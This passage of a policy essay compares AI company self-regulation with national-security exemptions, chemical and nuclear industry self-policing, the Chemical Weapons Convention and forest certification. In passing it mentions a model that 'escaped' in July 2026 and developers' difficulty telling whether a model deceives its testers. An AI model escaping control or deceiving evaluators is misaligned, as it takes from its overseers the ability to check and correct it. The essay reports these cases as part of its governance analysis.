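On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed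 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic is seeking the right to refuse without punishment, and no judge in either case has considered whether the government may use AI for those purposes.

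### What governments exempt from their own rules

Governments have mostly left the same uses out of their AI laws. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act's ban on social scoring would apply to a city council that scored its residents, but not to an intelligence service that built a similar system purely for national security. National law and human rights law would still apply to the intelligence service. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited what the Act could cover.

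The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law, including human rights. That condition gives courts a standard to apply, which is more than most usage policies offer people under surveillance.

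Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention in Geneva since 2014, and ten years later they had no treaty. These exemptions are therefore hard to defend by saying that rules on weapons belong in arms control talks.

### Nuclear weapons and the 2024 framework

States can still make promises that no company could. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An AI company cannot promise this because it does not own the weapons or command the people who launch them.

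The two presidents' promise is narrow. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and provides no way to check compliance. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the systems that warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend a response. An error by one of those systems could effectively determine the decision even if a human formally makes it. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party to the statement.

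Three weeks before the Lima statement, the Biden administration had set a broader rule for its own agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), dated 24 October, forbids agencies to take humans out of the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to warnings and recommendations, which the Lima statement does not cover.

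The framework prohibits nine uses of AI. For example, agencies may not use it to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They may not use it to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if it has been rigorously tested and trained people oversee the estimate. These prohibitions take the form of red lines, but they are one government's rules for itself rather than an international agreement.

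The framework's nine prohibitions would not have settled the Anthropic dispute in the company's favour. The framework bars tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights, so it would not clearly prohibit a programme that monitored everybody. Its drafters deferred to a separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Real-time biometric tracking for military or police action counts as "high-impact", so agencies may do it if they assess the risks, test the system and train the operators. An agency's chief AI officer can waive those precautions, but not the nine prohibitions, for renewable periods of up to a year.

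The objection that companies can rewrite their own rules applies equally to the government's framework, which a committee of deputies at the National Security Council can update. Agencies' additions to its lists may have classified annexes, while Anthropic at least has to publish each new version of its policy.

It is not publicly clear whether agencies still treat the framework's nine prohibitions as binding. Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out his 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, then told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, with its heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", does not suggest much commitment to the prohibitions.

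### What each instrument can reach

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Mass surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | The company | No | No | No |
| Company contracts and usage policies | One customer, while it remains a customer | Yes, if the company insists. Anthropic's limit covers Americans only | Yes, if the company insists | In principle |
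| EU AI Act | Developers and users in the EU market | Not if the use is exclusively for national security | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join | Each state may exempt national security, within human rights law | No | No |
| US framework of October 2024 | US agencies, if it still applies | Only tracking based solely on protected rights and similar cases | Left to a Pentagon directive | Yes, including advice to the president |
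| US–China statement of November 2024 | Two governments, politically | No | No | The decision only |

In the first two columns of uses, no state has accepted a firm ban on itself. Contracts come closest, but the only one whose terms became public in any detail ended when the customer left. States can go further, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did by accepting prohibitions on their own armed forces.

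Hegseth's clause, under which the Pentagon would buy AI "for all lawful uses", could make a prohibition on AI uses easier to apply, because the limits in every supplier's contract would change with the law. An act of Congress against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or a treaty that Congress wrote into American law, would bind the department whichever company's model it used, and no supplier would have to risk its business to insist on it. Someone would still have to find out what happens on classified networks. Suppliers that cannot see their customers' prompts could not do this, so it would fall to courts, legislators with security clearance, or inspectors whom both sides had agreed to admit.

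## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies have admitted inspectors for decades, some from governments and some from the industries' own associations. Both industries wrote their own safety rules after a disaster turned the public against them. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and in December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. The nuclear industry's rules have a good reputation, while the chemical industry's have a mixed one. Comparing the two gives some idea of what AI companies would need for their own rules to work.

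### Responsible Care and its results

Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, describes the programme's six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices.

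The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its progress, signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had never expelled one for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

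King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could do so because Congress had responded to Bhopal with a law that made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The two researchers used reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, dividing the pounds released by the size of accidental spill that a company must report. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore score:

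10 ÷ 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 11

King and Lenox then predicted each plant's score from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if its score was higher than predicted, and a company as improving if its plants' excess over their predicted scores shrank from one year to the next.

The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in the same business. Neither of two statistical models showed any benefit from joining. In one, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the other, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members sped up their cuts while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox admit that members might have looked worse because they reported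 more honestly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed a weakness in that comparison. Companies choose whether to join, and some may join because they already have a pollution problem. To get around this, they looked for something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. Because that pressure doesn't directly affect emissions in Louisiana, any change there probably comes from membership. The method fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to check statistically.

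Among 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, those owned by members of the programme emitted 15.9% more weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. Average emissions were falling by 4% a year, so membership set plants back by more than three years of normal progress.

The same economists got a very different result for serious accidents, those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. The estimate was only 0.66 when they matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members.

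The smaller estimate is easier to believe, because the larger one implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at plants that did not join. The larger estimate also met only a loose test of statistical significance, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents. But even the smaller estimate implies $180 million a year in avoided losses.

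The slides also suggest why accidents fell but pollution did not. An accident costs the company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, with help from workers who don't want to be hurt. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the pollutants, so a company that cut them often gained nothing.

This explanation fits AI fairly well. OpenAI has strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, since it would face lawsuits and embarrassment. A company has weaker reasons to stop its model from helping a terrorist, because the victims might never learn which model was involved, and the filters are expensive. Anthropic paid for such filters in 2025 anyway, so weaker reasons are sometimes enough.

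Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. When one company has an accident, customers, investors and regulators often punish its competitors too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm to competitors grew after a major crisis in the chemical industry and shrank once the industry had a self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by influencing "perception rather than the problem itself". The White House accord could similarly protect AI companies' reputations, whether or not it makes any model safer.

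### Outside certification

The obvious fix was outside verification. When Lenox criticised Responsible Care again in 2002, its defenders replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed outside certification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

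Two later studies compared members with non-members before and after certification and found no such improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. The studies may have missed a small effect, but they would probably have detected a large one.

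A likely reason is that certifiers examined the management system, and a company can manage its operations well while setting modest targets. The external auditors under the White House accord will likewise check whether each company's controls work as the company intended. The chemical industry's experience is a reason for auditors to measure outcomes as well, such as how often a model gets past its safeguards.

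Such measurements would have to be public before anyone could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They noted that they were studying one of the most heavily measured industries, in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

### The treaty on chemical weapons

In the 1990s, the association that ran Responsible Care in the United States also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with compulsory inspections. The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. They may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Each must also make these acts a crime under its own law, so a company that broke the ban could be prosecuted at home.

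Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private factories. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics and pesticides. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. These thresholds determine only which plants must be declared and which may be inspected, while the ban on phosgene as a weapon applies to any amount.

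The chemical industry helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention workable. Company representatives met officials from dozens of governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and firms in several countries hosted trial inspections, which showed negotiators what inspectors needed to see and what companies needed to keep secret. The treaty has an annex on confidential information. In 1997 the American chemical industry's association urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because it would restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Beijing scientists' idea of tying market access to common AI rules relies on the same incentive.

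It was easy for the chemical companies to help because the treaty banned something that hardly any of them wanted to sell. An AI developer is in a harder position because its model's skill at biology is part of the product. A ban on helping with weapons would restrict that skill unless the developer could reliably separate harmful requests from legitimate ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a mixed record. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, but the treaty's investigators concluded that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, yet none did in the first 25 years. Inspectors visit a couple of hundred of the several thousand industrial sites each year. Still, the treaty gives a government that doubts another's conduct a procedure to use and a text to cite, which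 the chemical industry's Responsible Care program never gave outsiders.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called on the government to prescribe strict standards and on the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described how it worked at the time.

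INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other power companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and up to two weeks writing and reviewing the report. If everyone worked throughout, each inspection took about two person-years.

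The team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant investigated its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it thought they led people to tick boxes. It shared useful lessons with every other plant without naming the site.

Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 power companies and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

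Insurance added a financial penalty for bad grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the power companies' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them, and each could owe well over $100 million per reactor. Executives therefore had a direct financial interest in how a competitor explained a bad grade.

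INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of the institute, from this remark. He credited the industry's self-regulation with surprising success and saw the industry as a community enforcing shared morals. Later research supports part of this. *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a government-commissioned review by Stoneturn Consultants, found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since 1979. No worker had received more than three rem in a year for a long time, although the legal limit was five. Injury and illness rates were a quarter to a fifth of those at plants burning fossil fuels.

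Those figures concern workers' safety, not the risk of a meltdown, and the consultants could not get an interview with INPO. The government also inspected the plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the industry's own efforts.

### Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can close a plant. INPO does not publish its grades, but it meets the NRC four times a year and warns it of serious problems at particular plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant by the time they wrote, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

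At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure failed until the regulator stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little about it. On 31 March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO thought the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and early in 1988 INPO's president bluntly told the company's board so. The company's president and chief executive both left within months, and the plant reopened in 1989. The NRC had the power to stop the reactors, and INPO knew the managers well enough to convince the board that they were the problem.

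INPO and the NRC both failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors had been visiting the plant while the hole grew. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it keep running until February 2002, and its inspector general later concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision. When the oil spill commission recommended a body like INPO for drilling, Greenpeace objected that INPO had "no public transparency" and had failed to avert this near miss. The criticism is fair, although the NRC, a public regulator, had not averted it either.

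In the 1990s POGO, a Washington group that monitors government agencies, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not yet verified 389 important safety improvements that plant operators said they had made. METR and Redwood Research were in a similar position with OpenAI's fixes in 2026.

INPO has an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which power companies founded in 1989 in response to the Chernobyl disaster. Before the Cold War ended, and without a treaty, it sent Soviet and Western engineers to review each other's plants. This is probably the best precedent for companies cooperating across borders while their governments are in conflict. But the association could only advise, and if a member ignored the advice, only that member's own government could act.

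Japan's government did not act. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant and belonged to the association, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site. The company had built no defence against one when a wave of about that height arrived in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

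Foreign reviewers had focused on how well staff ran their plants, and much less on whether a plant could survive a flood. The association later widened its reviews to cover emergency planning and some design questions. Inspectors from the same trade bring expertise but tend to share its assumptions. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model that escaped in July, which suggests that AI developers have similar assumptions.

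### The conditions for success, applied to AI companies

King and Lenox attribute the difference between Responsible Care and INPO to the number of firms, the level of competition and the presence of a regulator. The table adds a fourth factor, peer inspection, which Responsible Care never had.

| Condition | American nuclear power | American chemicals | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
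| Few firms | 26 power companies in 2010, all members | About 1,500, of which up to 160 were members | Six signed the accord, and twelve have published frameworks |
| Shared fate | Strong, through licensing, insurance and public opinion | Mostly reputation | Some shared reputation, but fierce competition |
| Inspection by equals | Every two years, with grades | Self-assessment, then outside certifiers | None, though some companies admit outside evaluators |
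| A state able to punish | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforce the law but not the codes | Law on deception, some state fines, improvised use of export controls |

AI companies come closest to the nuclear industry in their small number. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common reputation to pay for improvements that benefit everyone, and the rest find it hard to escape notice. But INPO covered every company that ran a reactor, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are outside the accord and can still sell or give away their models in most of the world.

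Shared fate is weaker among AI companies than it was among nuclear power companies. When INPO began, most American power companies were regional monopolies and state officials set their prices, so a company lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a safer plant. An AI company that runs into trouble may lose customers to a rival. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic carried on, confident in its own safeguards. That may have been a sound judgement, but power companies after Three Mile Island could not have credibly told the public that only one of them had a problem.

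A very bad accident might change this. Barnett and King cite a study which found that a drug recall by one manufacturer cut the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%, and that General Motors lost more than Ford or Chrysler when one of those two recalled cars. No AI accident has yet been serious enough to show whether investors and voters would also punish developers for a competitor's accident. Legislators could also make AI developers pay for each other's accidents, as the law already does for reactor owners.

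None of the accord's four layers involves one company's staff inspecting another company, although Trump said the signatories would be "policing each other". The companies have promised only to meet and agree on standards. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's released models and published the results. Going further would be awkward because a Google researcher on loan to OpenAI would learn how to build a better competitor to ChatGPT, whereas a reactor engineer on loan for 18 months learns how a neighbour trains its operators. Evaluators such as METR avoid this conflict and have good access, but few people are both independent and well enough informed to do the work.

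Plant managers talk frankly to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because its findings stay inside the industry, but this means the public has to trust that the system works. AI companies publish more about their rules than power companies did about their INPO grades. If AI companies set up a similar system of peer inspection, the inspectors might learn more than outsiders do now, but the public might be told less.

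AI companies are furthest from meeting the last condition. The NRC licensed each reactor and could suspend the licence. No US agency licenses frontier models, and officials who wanted Anthropic's models off the market in June had to use export rules. In the Tuck School article, King lists the features that effective programmes share, the first being that campaign groups or the threat of government regulation can discipline members. The American administration has repeatedly told AI companies that it prefers working with them to regulating them, which removes much of that threat.

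The oil spill commission cited a failure of self-regulation in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme meant to cover a gap in the law. The banks, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. In 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing is "not a substitute for government" but an important supplement to it.

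A regulator's powers are also useless if it is unwilling to use them, as Davis-Besse and Fukushima showed. A government that depends on AI companies for economic growth and military advantage has reasons to let a risky model run a little longer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor stays in one place, and closing it removes most of the danger. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so inspections at that point are of little use.

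INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like. Engineers had decades of experience with reactors whose designs changed slowly, and inspecting a plant every two years was enough. AI developers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and a company may train several generations of models in two years. An inspectorate for AI would need staff permanently inside the companies, and for some dangers it would have no accepted practice to enforce. These problems also count against a treaty that fixes technical standards, but less against a prohibition, which only has to specify what is forbidden.

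The rules that the two industries wrote for themselves dealt with accidents and pollution, not with whether a government could have nerve gas or who could build a nuclear bomb. States dealt with those questions in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, each with international inspectors, and the companies' rules worked inside those limits. Replacing international red lines with company thresholds would therefore give AI companies a job that neither industry had, at least where weapons are concerned.

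The one good argument left for self-regulation is that it is faster. American chemical companies had Responsible Care in place about five years after Bhopal, and the power companies founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. Negotiators in Geneva spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the industry cooperated and the use of such weapons in war had been banned since 1925. AI companies' rules may be all there is for a long time, as timber certification was after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992.

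## Forest certification after governments failed to agree a treaty

Chemical and nuclear companies' own rules worked alongside weapons treaties, but governments never agreed a treaty on forests. Since 1993 the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private organisation, has run a voluntary scheme that does part of what many governments wanted a forest convention to do. This makes forestry the closest precedent for using company thresholds in place of international red lines. The scheme has grown very large, but studies of its effect on deforestation have found modest benefits in some countries and none in others.

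### The failure at Rio

Governments signed conventions on climate change and biodiversity at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. On forests, they agreed only to a set of principles, which the United Nations (1992) published as a "non-legally binding authoritative statement". According to Wikipedia's *Forest Principles*, developing countries wanted more foreign aid to pay for setting forests aside, and developed countries resisted.

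Governments could not even agree to negotiate a treaty later. India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* (1992) reproduces a draft passage from the summit's action plan, whose disputed wording included the options to "negotiate an appropriate legal instrument" and to "develop appropriate international cooperation". The final text asked governments only to consider whether they needed international arrangements. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted another non-binding agreement on forests.

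Many environmental groups turned to the market instead, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) describe in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) held its founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993 after four years of consultations with governments, companies, campaigners and indigenous peoples, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Its founders had therefore started work before the 1992 Rio summit, and the failure to agree a treaty there made their project more important.

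FSC's *Our History* presents certification as an alternative to boycotts of forest products, which had made forest land less valuable and so given owners less reason to keep the trees. According to *Who We Are*, FSC's members sit in environmental, economic and social chambers with equal weight. Timber companies therefore help write the rules but cannot outvote everyone else.

### How certification works

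The FSC has ten principles, including workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and environmental harm, and dozens of more detailed criteria. National standards adapt these to local conditions. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) describe the auditing process in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* The FSC relies on accredited outside auditors, who visit a forest before certifying it for five years and return every year. They can demand corrections, and an owner who fails to make them can lose the certificate.

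A second kind of certificate covers the sawmills, factories and traders that handle the wood, so that shops can sell finished products with the FSC label. The first labelled product was a wooden spatula, sold in Britain in 1996 or 1997, according to FSC's timeline. Forest owners pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason not to be too strict. The owners hope to recover the cost through higher prices or access to buyers who insist on the label.

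Pressure on a few large buyers can achieve more than the choices of individual shoppers. In September 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. The retailer Home Depot then helped bring the campaigners together with Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land.

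### Rival labels

Timber companies that disliked the FSC's rules could start their own scheme. The US industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative friendlier to industry, according to *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020). *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) follows similar contests between the FSC and schemes backed by industry or landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden.

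Standards did not fall in the United States, although owners could choose between labels and might have been expected to pick the easiest. The 2004 book predicted that the rival standards would move closer together without ever meeting. *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2015) reported that both had become stricter.

The 2020 study compared the two American schemes on 48 issues, such as the size of clear-cuts and logging near streams. Both schemes had added detailed requirements, but the FSC had added more, and its additions were more likely to cost companies money. Many of the SFI's additions may have benefited companies. Added requirements are therefore poor evidence that a scheme has become stricter, and the same applies when an AI company publishes a longer framework.

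Outside reviewers criticised early versions of CERTFOR, the Chilean industry's scheme, for protecting natural forests weakly, but the final standard clearly limited the conversion of natural forests to plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, think competition from the FSC may have helped to strengthen it. Campaigners kept criticising CERTFOR, and Arauco and CMPC eventually sought FSC certification as well.

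### Where the certified forests are

FSC's *Looking back at our history* puts the certified area at more than 160 million hectares in 83 countries, or about 4% of the world's forest, up from 10 million hectares in the late 1990s. FSC's African site lists 11.2 million certified hectares in Africa for December 2025, about 7% of the worldwide total.

*Forest Certification in Developing and Transitioning Countries* (Cashore, Gale and colleagues, 2006) found that support for certification was strongest in North America and Europe, but most deforestation happens in the tropics. Certification is most attractive to owners who sell to demanding customers and already manage their forests well. Much tropical forest is cleared for cattle, soy or oil palms, and a rancher who burns a forest to make pasture has no use for a timber label.

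The same pattern can appear within a country, as in Mexico, where early certification efforts concentrated on communities that already looked after their forests well. Chile was a partial exception. The land that came under any of its three schemes (the FSC, CERTFOR and the 2003 promise) had been losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than twice the average for central Chile. Campaigners had targeted the companies that were clearing the most. But the owners who joined the FSC tended to have cleared less than those who joined the other schemes.

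### Whether certification slowed deforestation

Forest owners choose whether to join, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care, but the resulting bias is probably in the opposite direction. Careful owners are more likely to seek a certificate, so certified forests would look healthier than others even if certification had no effect.

Blackman and colleagues used satellite images to measure how much forest 3,010 Mexican forest holdings lost each year from 2001 to 2012. Of these holdings, 64 had been certified at some point. The researchers matched certified holdings with similar uncertified ones, and compared each holding with itself over time to remove the influence of anything about an owner that stays constant. They found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation, whether they looked at the first five years of certification, later years, particular regions or a particular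 method of logging.

The estimates pointed slightly towards more clearing, but with wide margins of error. In the matched comparison, certification added 0.03 percentage points to a normal annual loss of 0.11%, with a standard error of 0.03 points. Within two standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a cut of about a quarter to a rise of about 80%. The Mexican result therefore gives certification little support but does not prove that it failed. Certification might also have reduced damage that satellites miss, such as the thinning of a forest that remains standing.

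Inspection records may explain why the effect was small. An earlier study that Blackman worked on examined more than 1,000 corrections that auditors demanded from 35 Mexican holdings. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and social, economic and legal issues came up more often than changes in the forest.

The results from Chile were better. Heilmayr and Lambin compared how fast owners turned natural forest into plantations in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. The rate fell further on land covered by one of the three schemes than on similar land outside them, by between 2% and 23%, although the result was not statistically significant in one of their alternative calculations.

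The FSC reduced the annual rate of conversion the most, by 0.87 percentage points on land with no other scheme. The 2003 promise reduced it by 0.51 points, and CERTFOR alone had no significant effect. Heilmayr and Lambin think cooperation between companies and environmental groups may explain the ranking, but they do not claim that three schemes are enough to show this.

All three schemes had banned the conversion of natural forest, so a cut of even 23% looks poor. That figure understates how well owners kept their promises, because the second period began before the schemes took effect. Still, the schemes saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners in the study converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. Land covered by two or three schemes usually did no better than land covered by one, and sometimes did worse. AI companies that have signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord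 and written their own frameworks may likewise be adding less protection than the number of promises suggests.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, found that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Kalimantan by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but increased the area of gaps inside the remaining forest. Blackman and colleagues reviewed six studies that tried to control for differences between owners who apply for certification and those who don't. The Indonesian study was the only one to find a clear reduction in deforestation. The others, from Sweden, Peru, Cameroon, Honduras and Brazil, found little or no environmental benefit, though not all of them measured deforestation.

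### Governments return through trade law

Governments that could not agree on how to manage forests found it easier to control timber imports. In 2008 the United States extended the Lacey Act, an old law on wildlife trafficking, to illegally harvested timber. The European Union followed in 2010 with a regulation that banned such timber from its market. Neither law required timber-producing countries to sign a treaty. But both covered only illegal logging, so they did not apply if a government made the destruction of a forest legal.

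The EU's 2023 Deforestation Regulation goes much further. According to the law firm Matheson's guide *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), it covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, so it reaches farmers whom timber labels never could. A company that first sells these products in the EU, or exports them, must show that they were produced without deforestation and in line with the producing country's law. Importers must collect the coordinates of the land the goods came from.

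Ireland has proposed fines of up to €10 million or 4% of a company's EU turnover, whereas the FSC's strongest penalty is to withdraw its certificate.

Public rules can also be delayed or narrowed. The EU has postponed its deforestation regulation twice, and it now applies to larger companies from 30 December 2026 and to most small ones from June 2027. In September the European Commission removed leather from the list of products the regulation covers. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar i EUDR* (2026) reports that the Commission admitted this might create gaps and will reconsider the removal in a 2030 review.

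### Did private rules delay public ones?

There is some evidence that companies can head off laws by adopting voluntary rules. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found the effect only when nearly all had joined.

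Wider membership makes a self-regulatory scheme more useful but also weakens the demand for a law.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators. In the model, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt a regulator if one is active; otherwise they do so to end or avoid boycotts, and activists gain. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Forestry after Rio resembled the case without an active regulator, at least internationally. AI in the United States is closer to the case with one, since Congress could pass a law at any time.

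The history of forestry does not show that certification delayed government action much. The treaty talks failed over money, before the FSC existed. Chile's native forest law entered parliament before any of the three Chilean schemes began and passed 15 years later, in 2007, while they were running. Certification may still have made politicians feel less urgency, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

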